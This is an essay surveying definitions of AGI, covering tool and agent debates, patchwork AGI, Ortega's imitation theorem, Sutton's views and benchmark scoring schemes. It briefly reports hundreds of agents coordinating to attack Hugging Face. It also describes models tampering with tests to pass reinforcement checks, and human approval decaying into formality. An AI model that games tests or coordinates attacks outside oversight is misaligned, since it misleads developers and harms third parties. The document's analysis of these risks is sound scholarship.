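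Amdahl's law can support either Branwen or Drexler, depending on how much of the total time human approval takes. In share trading, human delay can be most of the total, which supports Branwen. Drexler's case is stronger when a director takes a day to approve a plan that will run for a year, because the approval adds less than 0.3 per cent. The weakness in Drexler's answer is that approval can become a formality. After a hundred good suggestions, the director may spend only a minute on the next one, giving up control without anyone having decided to hand it over.

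Finally, Ngo thought somebody would eventually build agents with unlimited goals, which would overtake the services because they would be more efficient and work harder at improving themselves. Drexler answers that the world would by then have highly capable services, including security services that could contain such agents, and that few people would have much use for the agents anyway. The last claim seems too optimistic, because a person who wants to get richer has an obvious use for a program that looks for any way to make money and needs no supervision.

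### Patchwork AGI and what "unified" adds

In *Distributional AGI Safety* (December 2025), Nenad Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind propose the "patchwork AGI" hypothesis that general capability may first appear in groups of agents that coordinate and have complementary skills, although no single agent is an AGI. One agent might be good at finding documents, another at analysing accounts and another at negotiating, and together they could run much of an office.

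This resembles CAIS, but the parts are agents, they may belong to different companies, and nobody has to design the whole. Testing the safety of each agent separately could miss what the group can do. Tomašev and his co-authors therefore want developers to study and govern the group. They propose that agents trade with each other in controlled markets that have audits, reputations and human oversight.

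Patchwork AGI makes it easier to see what "unified" adds to "general". Whether a system is unified depends on how conflicts between its parts are settled, not on how many parts it has. Ngo points out that one could call each lobe of the brain a service, and a person would be no less of an agent. Suppose a drug company's safety service and sales service disagree. If the outcome depends on who is in charge that week, the company has general capability without one set of goals. If something settles every such conflict in favour of the same long-term result, the company is a unified agent for practical purposes.

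A unified agent is more predictable because anyone who knows its goals can guess what it will do in untested situations. A patchwork of systems can't be predicted this way, but it can still do harm. Agents can also start to cooperate without a designer's approval, as hundreds of OpenAI's agents did in July 2026 when they attacked the model-hosting company Hugging Face. A collection doesn't need unity to count as general if "general" means that it can do most kinds of work.

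### The predictions and the products of 2026

By 2026, AI companies were selling products they called agents, but they defined the term differently. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) contrasts OpenAI's definition, "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", with Anthropic's, in which language models direct their own processes and use of tools. OpenAI's definition is about delegated work and Anthropic's is about control over method, but neither requires a system to have a goal that nobody assigned it.

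The same model can be at the centre of a tool, a service and an agent. It is a tool when it displays advice about flights, and a service when a travel website sends it hotel reviews to translate. It becomes an agent when a harness, the software that supplies its tools, memory and instructions, lets it book the flights. It therefore makes more sense to classify products than models. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) uses four scales: autonomy, efficacy (roughly, how much a system can affect its surroundings), goal complexity and generality. A system can be high on one scale and low on another. AlphaGo plays to win without help but can only play Go, while ChatGPT-3.5 could discuss almost anything but could only produce text.

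Karnofsky was right that very capable AI could run as a tool, as early chatbots mostly did, but wrong to expect tools to remain the normal case. Yudkowsky had pointed out at the time that most software acts without making suggestions first. A car, for example, adjusts its fuel mixture without asking the driver. Branwen's economic prediction has held up best. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book, says, as Branwen did, that companies build agents because their users want them.

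Both Karnofsky and Drexler rely on people to judge what an AI proposes, which is harder than it sounds. Lassiter and Bent describe research by Shome and colleagues in which some users were wrong about when they had to take over from an agent. Others hesitated to give it an instruction because they couldn't tell how far it would go.

Drexler's predictions have a mixed record. The separate specialist systems he imagined lost ground to general models, and demand for general agents is greater than he expected. But most of these agents work on a task a user gives them and then stop, much like the services he described, and companies still adapt general models to particular jobs. He also correctly predicted that machine learning would use books, news and other records to produce good models of what people approve of.

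Ngo was right about learned structure, but he also expected that the first strongly superhuman AGI would probably be an agent with open-ended goals. We don't yet know whether that prediction is correct. He cited a common belief among researchers that such a system would come from training agents by trial and error in simulated worlds. Branwen also emphasised what systems gain by acting. Today's models have benefited from trial and error too, but they acquired most of their breadth by predicting text that people had written.

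## Language models and what they learn from records of human behaviour

Language models are the central case for defining AGI by breadth, because nobody gave them a goal the way Hutter gave AIXI one. Developers adjusted a very large function until it predicted human writing, and that one procedure produced a wide range of abilities.

### Next-token training

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position in a document it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, based on the tokens so far. The training program compares these probabilities with the token that actually comes next. Over N tokens, the average penalty, or loss, is:

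L = −(1/N) × Σ ln p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

Here xₜ is the token at position t, p is the probability that the model gave it, and ln is the natural logarithm. The loss is 0 if the model gave the right token a probability of 1, about 0.69 if it gave 0.5, and about 4.61 if it gave 0.01. The program works out how a slight change in each parameter would affect the loss, adjusts every parameter a little in the direction that lowers it, and moves on to the next batch of text.

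Suppose one model has learned only which words tend to appear near each other, while a second can complete these three passages fairly reliably.

| Passage | Next word | First model: probability (loss) | Second model: probability (loss) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The capital of Hungary is | Budapest | 0.02 (3.91) | 0.95 (0.05) |
| 17 × 24 = | 408 | 0.01 (4.61) | 0.90 (0.11) |
| He left the key in the drawer. While he was out, she moved it to the shelf. He came back and looked in the | drawer | 0.05 (3.00) | 0.80 (0.22) |
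| Average loss | | 3.84 | 0.13 |

The formula has no term for geography, arithmetic or other people's beliefs. Training still favours the second model, because the people who wrote the text knew some geography, did sums and described characters with beliefs, and their next words depended on all of this. The same holds for aims, since anything in the model that tracks what a seller wants from a negotiation will help predict the seller's next offer.

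A language model achieves the lowest possible loss when the probability it gives each continuation matches how often writers produce it. If seven in ten writers repeat a popular mistake in some context, the best prediction gives that mistake a probability of 0.7. To get a good chess move from such a model, a user has to make the text look like the record of a game between strong players, because a good prediction of a beginner's game includes the blunders.

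Learning to predict human text doesn't limit a language model to the abilities of the people who wrote it. Yudkowsky points out that predicting text can be much harder than writing it. A person who writes "3599 = 59 × 61" may have started with the two primes and multiplied them, but a model that reads from left to right has to factor 3599 to predict what follows the equals sign.

### Simulators and role play

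If a model can predict a general's speech and a pacifist's equally well, it is odd to ask which of them it agrees with. *Simulators* (2022), an essay by the pseudonymous writer janus, extends this observation to a general account of language models. It describes a model trained only on prediction as a simulator, rather than an agent, an oracle or a tool. The model simulates the characters in its text, and is closer to a set of physical laws than to anything those laws govern. It can portray agents with any goal and any degree of skill, because the training objective measures only how well its predictions match the text.

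*Role play with large language models* (2023), by Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds, applies a similar idea to chatbots, using the game of twenty questions as an example. A chatbot says it has thought of an object, answers the player's questions and finally reveals the object. If the player has the program generate that last answer again, it may name a different object that fits all the earlier answers equally well. Unlike a person playing honestly, the chatbot never chose an object at the start. The paper therefore describes it as maintaining many possible characters and narrowing them down as the conversation goes on.

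This describes breadth without a unified agent. The goals belong to the characters, and a new prompt can replace them. But the distinction gives little protection once a character can act. Shanahan and his colleagues observed that a user tricked by a chatbot into sending real money would find little consolation in learning that it was only playing a role.

The simulator account also fits the models of 2022 better than later ones. Companies now train their models to produce one character, the helpful assistant, in nearly every conversation. The more reliably this training works, the less it matters in practice whether the goals belong to the model or to the character.

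### Ortega's universal imitator

None of this shows how far imitation could go in principle. Ortega (2026) addresses that question in *Universal Artificial Intelligence as Imitation*, using a mixture of computable hypotheses weighted towards simpler ones, as in AIXI. Each of Ortega's hypotheses is a program that generates the whole transcript, including the actions, whereas AIXI's describe only the environment. His agent has no reward to maximise and acts by sampling from its own prediction of what comes next.

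Suppose hospital records show that doctors write "start antibiotics" after a blood test reveals a bacterial infection. Someone reading the records can infer from those words that the test was positive, but the same words are no evidence of the result if a program writes them without having seen the test. A program that treats its own words like the records will carry on as though the test had come back positive.

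Ortega therefore treats the agent's actions as choices and only the world's responses as evidence. The weight of a program p after some history is proportional to:

w(p) × Π νₚ(oₖ | earlier history, aₖ)

Here w(p) is the program's starting weight, aₖ is the agent's k-th action, oₖ is the world's response, and νₚ is the probability that p gave to that response. Π means that these probabilities are multiplied together. The probability that p gave to the *action* does not appear. Suppose two equally weighted programs make the same predictions about a sauce, but one gives a 90 per cent chance that the agent will add salt and the other gives 10 per cent. If the agent adds salt, counting that as evidence would shift the odds to nine to one, although nobody has learned anything about the sauce. Under Ortega's rule, the odds stay even after the agent adds salt and after the result is observed, since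 both programs made the same prediction about the result.

An agent that never learns from its own actions must learn how to act from someone else's. Ortega gives the example of a cooking lesson in which the chef takes some steps and leaves others to the learner. The right step for the learner, which Ortega calls the counterfactual action, is whatever the chef would have done. The learner can't tell in advance whose turn is next. Formally, a coin flip determines who takes each step, and the coin's bias may depend on what the learner has seen so far but not on the step the chef is about to take. The learner can therefore use the steps the chef demonstrates to learn the steps it has to supply.

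Let Dₜ measure how far the agent's probabilities for its t-th action are from those of the chef, or in general of the world, μ. (It is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the extra log loss from using the agent's probabilities in place of the world's.) Ortega proves that:

Σ E[Dₜ] ≤ r × C, where C = −ln w(μ)

E is the expected value, w(μ) is the starting weight of the program that describes the world, and r is the highest odds that any step falls to the agent. Suppose the program is 1,000 bits long and the coin is fair. Then the program's weight is 2 to the power −1,000, r is 1, and C is about 693. If there is exactly one right action at each step, the agent makes at most about 693 mistakes on average, however long the lesson goes on. If the agent takes nine steps in every ten, r is 9 and the limit rises to about 6,238.

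The proof relies on the mixture including the true program from the start, which means that its total log loss on everything the world writes can exceed the true program's by at most C. The same limit applies to the excess loss on the chef's demonstrations, since they are part of what the world writes. The coin flip then extends this limit, multiplied by the odds, to the agent's own steps.

A bad choice of reference machine can make C much larger, but it can't keep this agent on a useless policy forever, because the chef keeps showing it the right step. Leike and Hutter showed that a bad choice can keep AIXI on a useless policy forever, since AIXI has no such teacher.

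### What the theorem establishes

Ortega shows that general competence can be defined without reward maximisation. For any computable rule that maps prompts to responses, even a partly random one, he constructs a teaching arrangement in which the agent learns the rule with only finitely many large errors. New prompts keep appearing, so the agent can't succeed by memorising old answers. Maximising a reward is one rule it can learn. Others include following a constitution, keeping within a safety constraint and apologising at the right moment.

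This is a counterexample to the view that generality has to mean maximising something, but it does not show that a general imitator lacks goals. If the chef is a ruthless planner, an agent that copies the chef accurately will behave like one. A general imitator may also lack skill in the ordinary sense, because it is always judged against what the world would have written, so an agent that accurately copies a bad chef will cook badly.

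Ortega says his result does not guarantee safety. A limit of 693 mistakes is reassuring in a kitchen, but in a nuclear power station one mistake may be too many. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2021), an earlier theory for imitators that are never reset, focused more on this problem and aimed at "keeping unlikely events unlikely".

The assumption about the coin is the hardest to apply to real language models. Ortega lists two ways it can fail. The demonstrations may cover mostly easy cases while the agent faces the hard ones, or the agent may be able to tell from the context that its turn is coming. Both happen with chatbots, because people publish finished proofs far more often than failed attempts, and the format of a conversation marks whose turn it is. A standard model also processes its own earlier words in much the same way as anyone else's, which is the mistake in the antibiotics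 example.

No computer can run Ortega's agent or AIXI. Any imitator that a computer can run will fail in some world, such as one that runs a copy of the imitator and always writes the symbol to which the copy assigns the lower probability. A computable imitator can handle every world up to a given length of description, but its own program must grow roughly in proportion to that length. On this account, breadth has no upper limit, and an actual system becomes broader partly by getting bigger.

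### Sutton's objection

Dwarkesh Patel's *Richard Sutton* (September 2025) is an interview with the computer scientist who helped found reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. Sutton called having a goal "the essence of intelligence". He argued that language models learn what a person did in a given situation but cannot tell whether it was a good thing to do, and that without a goal there is no right thing to say.

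Patel proposed that predicting the next token is itself a goal. Sutton replied that it isn't a substantive one, because predicting tokens does not influence which tokens arrive. This is true of training on a fixed collection of text, but when the model writes, each token it produces becomes part of its next input, and with the right software attached a few tokens can send an email. A language model in use is therefore an agent in the thin engineering sense. Sutton also requires something that counts as success.

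Sutton also objected that language models don't learn from what happens to them. A model may predict what a person would say, but it does not change when the person says something unexpected. Patel answered that a model working on a mathematics problem will often switch to another approach when the first is failing. Sutton was not persuaded, and in a later interview, Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he complained that the parameters never change once people are using the model. He and Javed argue that the world is so much more complex than any mind or simulator that knowledge gathered in advance will never be enough.

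The objection that current models don't keep learning is separate from the objection that they have no agenda. A thermostat has a target but doesn't learn, and a weather model could keep learning from each day's rain without having a goal. The objection about learning is the better argument against calling current models general, and it fits Wang's definition, but it isn't a reason to require an agenda.

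Sutton supported his view by pointing out that infants wave their hands about without anyone showing them how, and that "squirrels don't go to school". Patel brought up the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, who holds that nobody in the Arctic could work out from scratch how to hunt and prepare a seal, so each generation has to copy its elders. Sutton agreed with Henrich but regarded such copying as a small addition to basic trial-and-error learning. That addition may be small in the history of animals, but what people learn through it includes law, engineering, medicine and mathematics, which make up most of any list of tasks for AGI.

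Even if intelligence requires a goal, someone else can supply it. Sutton likes John McCarthy's definition of intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals. A commenter on *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Richard Sutton* replied that those goals needn't be the system's own, since "an intelligent servant is quite conceivable". Sutton more or less grants that an assigned goal is enough. When Patel mentioned models that had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, Sutton said that they are "in some way given that goal to find the proof".

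### Exact and approximate AGI

Another objection to calling language models AGI would apply even if they could do everything people do. Commenting on Zvi's LessWrong essay *Yes, AI Continues To Make Rapid Progress, Including Towards AGI* (2025), Thane Ruthenis said that even a language model capable of wiping out humanity would not be an AGI. Ruthenis agreed that progress was rapid and put the chance of language models becoming transformative or catastrophic at about 20 per cent.

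For Ruthenis, general intelligence is a particular algorithm that humans run and that other systems can only approximate. One of the arguments concerns an infinitely large flowchart that lists the right action for every possible sequence of observations. It would behave exactly like an AGI without having the structure of one. Make the flowchart finite and it becomes an approximation, which gets rapidly worse as it shrinks. (Block's giant table, which Legg and Hutter were happy to call intelligent, is a close relative.)

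Another commenter, niplav, asked why anyone would define AGI by its internals when its effects are what matter. Ruthenis answered with a comparison to polynomials that approximate a function. For example, the polynomial x − x³/6 closely approximates the sine of x when x is small. At x = 0.5 the true value is 0.4794 and the polynomial gives 0.4792. At x = 5 the true value is about −0.96 and the polynomial gives about −15.8, an error that tests near zero would not reveal. Ruthenis argued that treating an approximate AGI as an agent may similarly predict its behaviour well in some situations and fail badly in others.

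niplav's own criterion was any software that could cause human extinction even if people tried to prevent it. Someone objected that a program for steering an asteroid into the Earth could meet it without being an AGI. A definition by effects therefore needs some requirement of breadth as well, or it counts a very specialised guidance system as generally intelligent.

The disagreement is over whether there is an exact algorithm to approximate. Mathematicians can define the sine function without mentioning the polynomials that approximate it, but nobody has written down the algorithm that Ruthenis has in mind. niplav suspected that there are many ways of thinking, which differ along many dimensions, and that no single one deserves to be called the algorithm. Another participant observed that human decisions are noisy approximations too, yet people can check their work and reach any precision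 they need in mathematics or engineering. An approximation that can do this might also be able to build the exact version.

Ruthenis expected approximations of general intelligence to differ from the real thing. They may need far more computing power, have much more uneven abilities, and be unable to extend their own autonomy or enter new fields without a real general intelligence to guide them.

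The prediction about efficiency looks correct if one counts data as well as computation. Someone who hears or reads 30,000 words a day takes in about 220 million in twenty years. A training set of one trillion words, which is small by current standards, is over 4,500 times as large. This comparison somewhat overstates the model's inefficiency, because evolution had already shaped the person's brain and no one person knows as much as the model does. The inefficiency is also a matter of degree and doesn't mean that the model fails to learn.

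Unevenness is harder to use as a test. Ruthenis expected approximations to be brilliant at some problems and worse than a toddler at others, depending on the training data. Models have had such gaps, but people have them too, and a law professor may be hopeless at repairing a tap. A better test is whether a gap closes only when a company collects data for that task. If it closes when training improves something else, that is evidence against Ruthenis's view.

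METR measures autonomy by estimating a model's time horizon. This is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. Ruthenis suggested that horizons should grow faster than exponentially if language models are acquiring the general skill that people have, and might stay on the existing trend indefinitely if they are not. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put the doubling time at 89 days since 2024, compared with roughly 196 days over the whole period since 2019. In May, METR reported a horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview.

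That is weak evidence against Ruthenis. A single speed-up could be a shift to a steeper exponential trend, and companies were also spending more and training directly on long tasks. METR warns that its current tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, which is where the two predictions would start to differ. Long horizons also don't show whether a model can open up a new field without guidance, though Chen and his co-authors would reply that few people can do that either.

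### What reinforcement learning adds

After a model has learned to imitate human writing by predicting text, developers now train it further by reinforcement learning on tasks with a checkable result, such as a mathematics problem with a known answer or a program that has to pass a set of tests. The model makes many attempts, a checker scores them, and the training program adjusts the model so that it is more likely to produce attempts similar to the successful ones.

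One common version looks for probabilities π that maximise the following quantity:

E[R] − β × KL(π ‖ π₀)

R is the score, π₀ is the original model, KL is the same divergence as in Ortega's theorem, and β sets how strongly the method penalises departures from the original. The best solution multiplies the original probability of each answer by e^(R/β) and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose the original model answers a question correctly 10 per cent of the time because 10 per cent of the people who wrote about such questions got them right. Perfect imitation would keep the success rate at 10 per cent. If a correct answer scores 1, a wrong one scores 0, and β = 0.25, the best solution raises it to about 86 per cent.

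The formula also shows that imitation helps by making correct answers frequent enough to reinforce. If the original model finds the answer once in a million attempts, the same calculation gives a success rate of only about 0.005 per cent, and if it never finds it, there is nothing to reinforce. Patel argued to Sutton that imitation gives a model a reasonable starting point, from which it gets some answers right and can then learn from experience. Sutton replied that, historically, researchers who start from human knowledge tend to become attached to it, and methods that rely on experience and computation eventually overtake theirs. He may be right about which method wins, but that doesn't make it impossible to combine imitation with learning from experience.

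"Function approximation over behavioural data" is an incomplete description of a frontier model, because developers also train it with reinforcement learning. This is still function approximation in a broad sense, since it adjusts parameters, but it reinforces whatever passes a check, including solutions that no person ever wrote. AlphaGo had already gone beyond its human examples in this way by playing against itself. The check can also reward the wrong thing. If a model makes a program pass by tampering with the tests, training reinforces the tampering, although the developer would not recommend it and examples of good programming do not include it.

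Models also still learn by imitating people. Ruthenis quotes a passage, also found in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025), about companies spending billions of dollars on doctors, scientists and other experts who write out questions, answers and reasoning for models to learn from. Companies also build close copies of popular websites so that models can practise using them. The passage compares these efforts to the expert systems of earlier decades, in which programmers entered specialists' rules by hand. Ruthenis's example is Cyc, which took 2,000 person-years and 200 million dollars to accumulate 30 million statements about the world but never began to learn on its own, as its builders had hoped it would.

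The comparison with Cyc is fair about how much human expertise language models need, but less fair about what they can do, since they can already apply what they have learned to conversations and programs that nobody planned for. Still, the need to pay for so many examples suggests that these models generalise less readily than an able human trainee, who can use a website without first practising on a replica.

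Under a breadth definition, it doesn't matter whether an ability came from imitation, reinforcement or both. But language models trained with reinforcement are a weaker example of breadth without agency. The models that janus described acquired a wide range of abilities from prediction alone, which is good evidence that much of breadth doesn't require training towards a goal. Developers then trained later models to finish tasks, partly because prediction alone had not made models good at long ones. These later models can pursue an assigned goal through many steps and adjust when something fails, so they are goal-directed at least until the task ends. Experiments on the models themselves are needed to find out whether this training also produces goals that outlast the task.

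## Scoring AI systems against human cognitive abilities

People who define AGI by breadth have to decide how much breadth is enough, usually by comparing an AI system with humans. The result depends on which humans the testers choose, how they combine scores for different abilities, and whether they treat something like planning as an ability or as a sign of agency.

### Levels of performance and a separate scale for autonomy

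*Levels of AGI*, a Google DeepMind paper (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), reviewed nine earlier definitions and proposed a grid instead of a single threshold. One axis is generality, which is either narrow or general, and the other is performance.

| Level | Performance | Narrow example | General example (2023) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT |
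| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | None |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | None |
| 4. Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile | AlphaGo | None |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures | None |

The percentiles refer only to adults who already have the skill. Suppose fifty people in a sample of a thousand can read Finnish. A system that reads it badly does better than the other 950, but Morris and colleagues would rank it only against the fifty who can.

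A general system reaches a level by performing at that level on "most" cognitive tasks. Morris and colleagues did not say what share counts as "most", but they expected it to be very high, though below 100 per cent, because individual people's abilities are uneven too. They did not supply the tasks either. Nobody can list everything a general intelligence might do, so they wanted a test that people could keep adding tasks to. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel object that the grid makes generality all or nothing, and they divide it into five levels instead. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) adds that the levels have no fixed procedure for revision, which leaves revision largely to the laboratory that wrote them.

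Autonomy has its own scale, which describes how people work with a system. At the lowest levels, a person does everything or uses AI as a tool for routine parts of a job. Further up, AI acts as a consultant when someone asks for help, then as an equal collaborator, then as an expert that leads the work while a person guides it. The top level, "AI as an Agent", is full autonomy. Greater capability makes the higher levels practical, but whoever deploys a system can still choose a lower one, so an AGI could be used only as a tool. By contrast, *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025) includes minimum scores for both autonomy and generality among its conditions for AGI.

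Morris and colleagues expected that full autonomy would probably require Virtuoso AGI or superintelligence, and listed misalignment among its risks. Companies have since sold agents that carry out long tasks without supervision, although nobody has shown that the underlying models outperform 99 per cent of skilled adults at most cognitive work. These agents are not fully autonomous, because users still give them their tasks. But they support rating capability and autonomy on separate scales, because how much autonomy a system gets depends on what companies want to sell as well as on what it can do.

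### Ten abilities at ten per cent each

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) supplied a list of tasks and a numerical score, both of which the grid lacked. It defines AGI as an AI whose thinking is at least as versatile and proficient as that of "a well-educated adult". The list comes from Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which psychologists built from about a century of test results by finding which tests the same people tend to do well on. Hendrycks and colleagues took ten broad abilities from the theory, gave each 10 per cent of the total score, and reserved the name AGI for a score of 100 per cent.

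| Ability | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Predict what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the warranty period in a document | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve a geometry problem | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Work out what a character in a story knows | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Add a number to a list, then reverse the list | 2 | 4 |
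| Long-term memory storage | Recall the plot of a film from last weekend | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Name many uses for a pencil | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Find the way through a maze | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Transcribe a talk | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Copy out a text quickly | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27 | 57 |

Retrieval concerns knowledge a system already has. Both models could recall a great deal from their training, but neither got any of the four points for avoiding invented facts. Storage concerns new experience, so a model with no storage can discuss the draft of a novel while the text is in front of it, but can't say the next day how the draft ended.

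Full marks represent the level of a well-educated adult, so ability beyond that earns no extra points. GPT-5 already has all ten points for mathematics, and a later model that solved famous open problems would also get ten.

In August 2026 the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, so the well-known 57 per cent was the score of a year-old model, GPT-5. Newer models do far better on many other tests, but there is no way to convert those results into points on this scale. Anyone can give a newer model the tasks by hand, though different graders may reach different totals.

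Agency counts for very little of the total score. Planning and adaptation, both under on-the-spot reasoning, are worth one point each. Hendrycks and colleagues define a separate category, "Self-Sustaining AI", for a system that can operate indefinitely without help, acquire resources and defend its existence. They think it could arrive before or after AGI. Co-author Steve Omohundro helped develop the argument for instrumental convergence, so at least one person who worries about resource-seeking machines was willing to leave resource-seeking out of the definition of AGI.

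### An average of 57 per cent and a geometric mean of zero

As percentages of the available points, GPT-5's ten scores are 90, 100, 100, 70, 40, 0, 40, 40, 60 and 30. Their arithmetic mean is 57. Their geometric mean, the tenth root of their product, is zero because the storage score is zero. The geometric mean of the other nine scores is about 58.

Adding the scores makes sense if a strength can make up for a weakness, while multiplying them makes sense if every ability is necessary. Hendrycks and colleagues lean towards the second view, since they compare a mind to an engine limited by its weakest component. They warn that a system with a total of 90 per cent but zero for memory storage would have a form of amnesia, and they recommend publishing all ten scores along with the total.

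Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, covers the range between these views with a family of averages:

M(p) = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + s₁₀^p) / 10)^(1/p)

Here s₁ to s₁₀ are the ten scores, and p sets how much a high score can make up for a low one. At p = 1 the formula gives the arithmetic mean. As p approaches 0 it approaches the geometric mean, which low scores pull down more, and at p = −1 it gives the harmonic mean, which they pull down further still. Fourati's overall score is the average of M(p) over p from −1 to 1.

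| Model | p = 1 | p = 0.5 | p = 0 | p = −0.5 | p = −1 | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 27% | 16% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 7% |
| GPT-5 | 58% | 50% | 16% | 0% | 0% | 24% |

(Fourati used an earlier total of 58 per cent for GPT-5.)

The 16 per cent in the middle is an artefact, because the true geometric mean is zero. Fourati replaced each zero with one millionth to keep the calculation from breaking down. The tenth root of a millionth is about a quarter, so the substitution has a large effect, and a number a thousand times smaller would have halved the result to 8 per cent. The overall score depends less on the substitution, and only falls from 24 to about 22 per cent without it.

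Fourati argues that a score of 24 per cent is more realistic than 58 because two versions of GPT-5 scored roughly 10 and 18 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles. This is weak support, since those percentages depend on how hard the puzzles are. The better argument for the measure is that it penalises a serious gap in ability without letting that gap reduce the whole score to zero.

The geometric mean is also too sensitive to small improvements. If GPT-5's storage score rose from 0 to 1 per cent of the available points, few users would notice any difference in the model, but its geometric mean would jump from 0 to about 39 per cent. Its arithmetic mean would rise by a tenth of a percentage point.

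### Profiles instead of totals

Burnell and colleagues avoid this problem by reporting a separate score for each faculty and no total. Their framework has ten faculties, eight of them basic: perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing and controlling one's own thinking) and executive functions (directing behaviour towards goals). The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine the basic ones. Testers would give the same tasks and tools to the system and to a representative sample of adults who have completed secondary school. For each faculty, they would report the percentage of the sample that the system outperforms.

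Burnell and colleagues expect a system above the median on all ten faculties to do well in many real situations. They also describe one at the 99th percentile on all ten, which could match almost anyone in the sample. Neither profile is an official threshold for AGI, and most educated adults would not meet even the first. If the faculties were independent, only one person in 1,024 would be above the median on all ten. Human abilities correlate, so the real share is larger, but it is still less than half. It would therefore be strange to deny that a machine has general intelligence because it falls short of this profile.

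The profiles cover only hypothetical systems. Good tests of metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition are scarce, and many existing tests are public, so a model may have trained on the answers.

Burnell and colleagues also want to test whole systems, including built-in tools, because companies rarely disclose how their products are put together. The result then depends on the harness, a problem they compare to saying that a person becomes more intelligent when given a calculator. Suppose a harness lets a model write notes to a file and read them the next day. Burnell and colleagues deliberately take no position on how a memory should work, so the notes could count. Hendrycks and colleagues are suspicious of such workarounds, which they call "capability contortions". For example, they object to compensating for missing storage by putting everything the model needs to know into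 its current input, which takes a lot of computation and fails once a task requires weeks of accumulated experience.

That objection is partly about performance, and tests could confirm it. But Hendrycks and colleagues also want to know whether a system has the underlying human ability or is compensating for its absence. Their definition gives some weight to how a system does things, so it isn't purely a breadth definition.

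### The argument that AGI already exists

Chen, Belkin, Bergen and Danks start from a common informal definition, a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can. They then remove requirements that individual people would fail. On their account, general intelligence requires breadth across fields such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, with real depth in each. As Johnson summarises it, general intelligence doesn't require perfection, mastery of every subject, a human way of thinking or superhuman ability.

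We judge whether other people understand something by what they say and do. Chen and his co-authors apply the same standard to machines, using three tiers of evidence. The first tier is conversation. In a Turing test run by other researchers at their university, people judged GPT-4.5 to be human 73 per cent of the time, more often than they judged the actual humans to be. Chen and his co-authors conclude that if individual humans have general intelligence, so do these models.

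They give the Oracle of Delphi as an example of intelligence without agency. They add that people happen to have both intelligence and autonomy, which makes the two easy to confuse, and that autonomy matters for moral responsibility rather than for intelligence. Will Conner replied in the comments on Daily Nous that neither point answers the objection. He wrote that general intelligence plausibly requires the ability to carry knowledge from one domain to another, form new goals in response to unfamiliar situations, and pursue them adaptively.

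Conner is right that the oracle example assumes what it needs to prove. It shows that people would call such an oracle intelligent, but not that anything could answer every hard question without forming goals along the way. Yudkowsky raised the same difficulty in his reply to Karnofsky, since a program that plans original research has to decide what to try first. But the goals such a program forms are intermediate ones that serve somebody else's question. Conner's requirement is compatible with an oracle that forms many such goals but has no agenda of its own.

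Other critics reject the step from behaviour to intelligence. The philosopher Tim Maudlin argued on Daily Nous that the origin of a behaviour is part of the evidence for whether it shows intelligence. A shopper can recognise fruit at a glance, but shouldn't rely on a glance after learning that many people are making convincing imitations. This is a good reason to discount fluent conversation, which developers trained these models to produce. It is a weaker reason to discount a correct solution to a new mathematics problem, because a proof without errors is valid however it was produced.

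In *AI and the human mind*, a reply published in *Nature*, Vannacci (2026) argues that human minds differ from language models in how fully we can explain them. Statistical prediction of tokens already explains what language models do, but we have no complete account of how human minds produce behaviour. Vannacci would accept that a system is AGI only on evidence that its known mechanism can't fully account for its behaviour. No computer program could meet this condition, since the steps a program carries out always account for its output, yet Vannacci says that AGI is possible in principle. People would also fail the condition if neuroscientists fully explained the brain, though they would still be intelligent.

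### Why two breadth definitions disagree

Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 little more than half marks, and four months later Chen and his co-authors announced that AGI had arrived. Newer models had come out in between, but the two groups disagree mainly because they treat missing abilities differently. Both use educated people as the standard, and neither requires a system to have a body or its own agenda.

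Hendrycks and colleagues require a system to have all ten abilities. Chen and his co-authors think general intelligence has no sharp boundary, and they let strong evidence in many areas outweigh a gap in one. David Duffy, another commenter on Daily Nous, compared language models to people with neurological conditions such as Korsakoff's syndrome, which damages memory, and did not think such a condition would mean someone lacks general intelligence. That seems right, though it also seems that a person who forgets every conversation can't do everything a well-educated adult can do. These judgements are compatible because having a general kind of intelligence is different from having the full human range of abilities.

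The two groups also disagree about which abilities to include. Hendrycks and colleagues give speed 10 per cent of the total, while Chen and his co-authors do not consider speed or efficiency a defining part of intelligence. They argue that someone who needs ten years to master chess plays just as well as someone who needs one. Dropping both speed and memory storage would raise GPT-5 from 57 to 67.5 per cent, still well short of 100, so the choice of abilities explains only part of the difference. The rest comes from the passing mark and from what counts as a pass. Chen and his co-authors treat an olympiad medal as important evidence, but it cannot raise a mathematics score that is already at its maximum under Hendrycks and colleagues' scoring.

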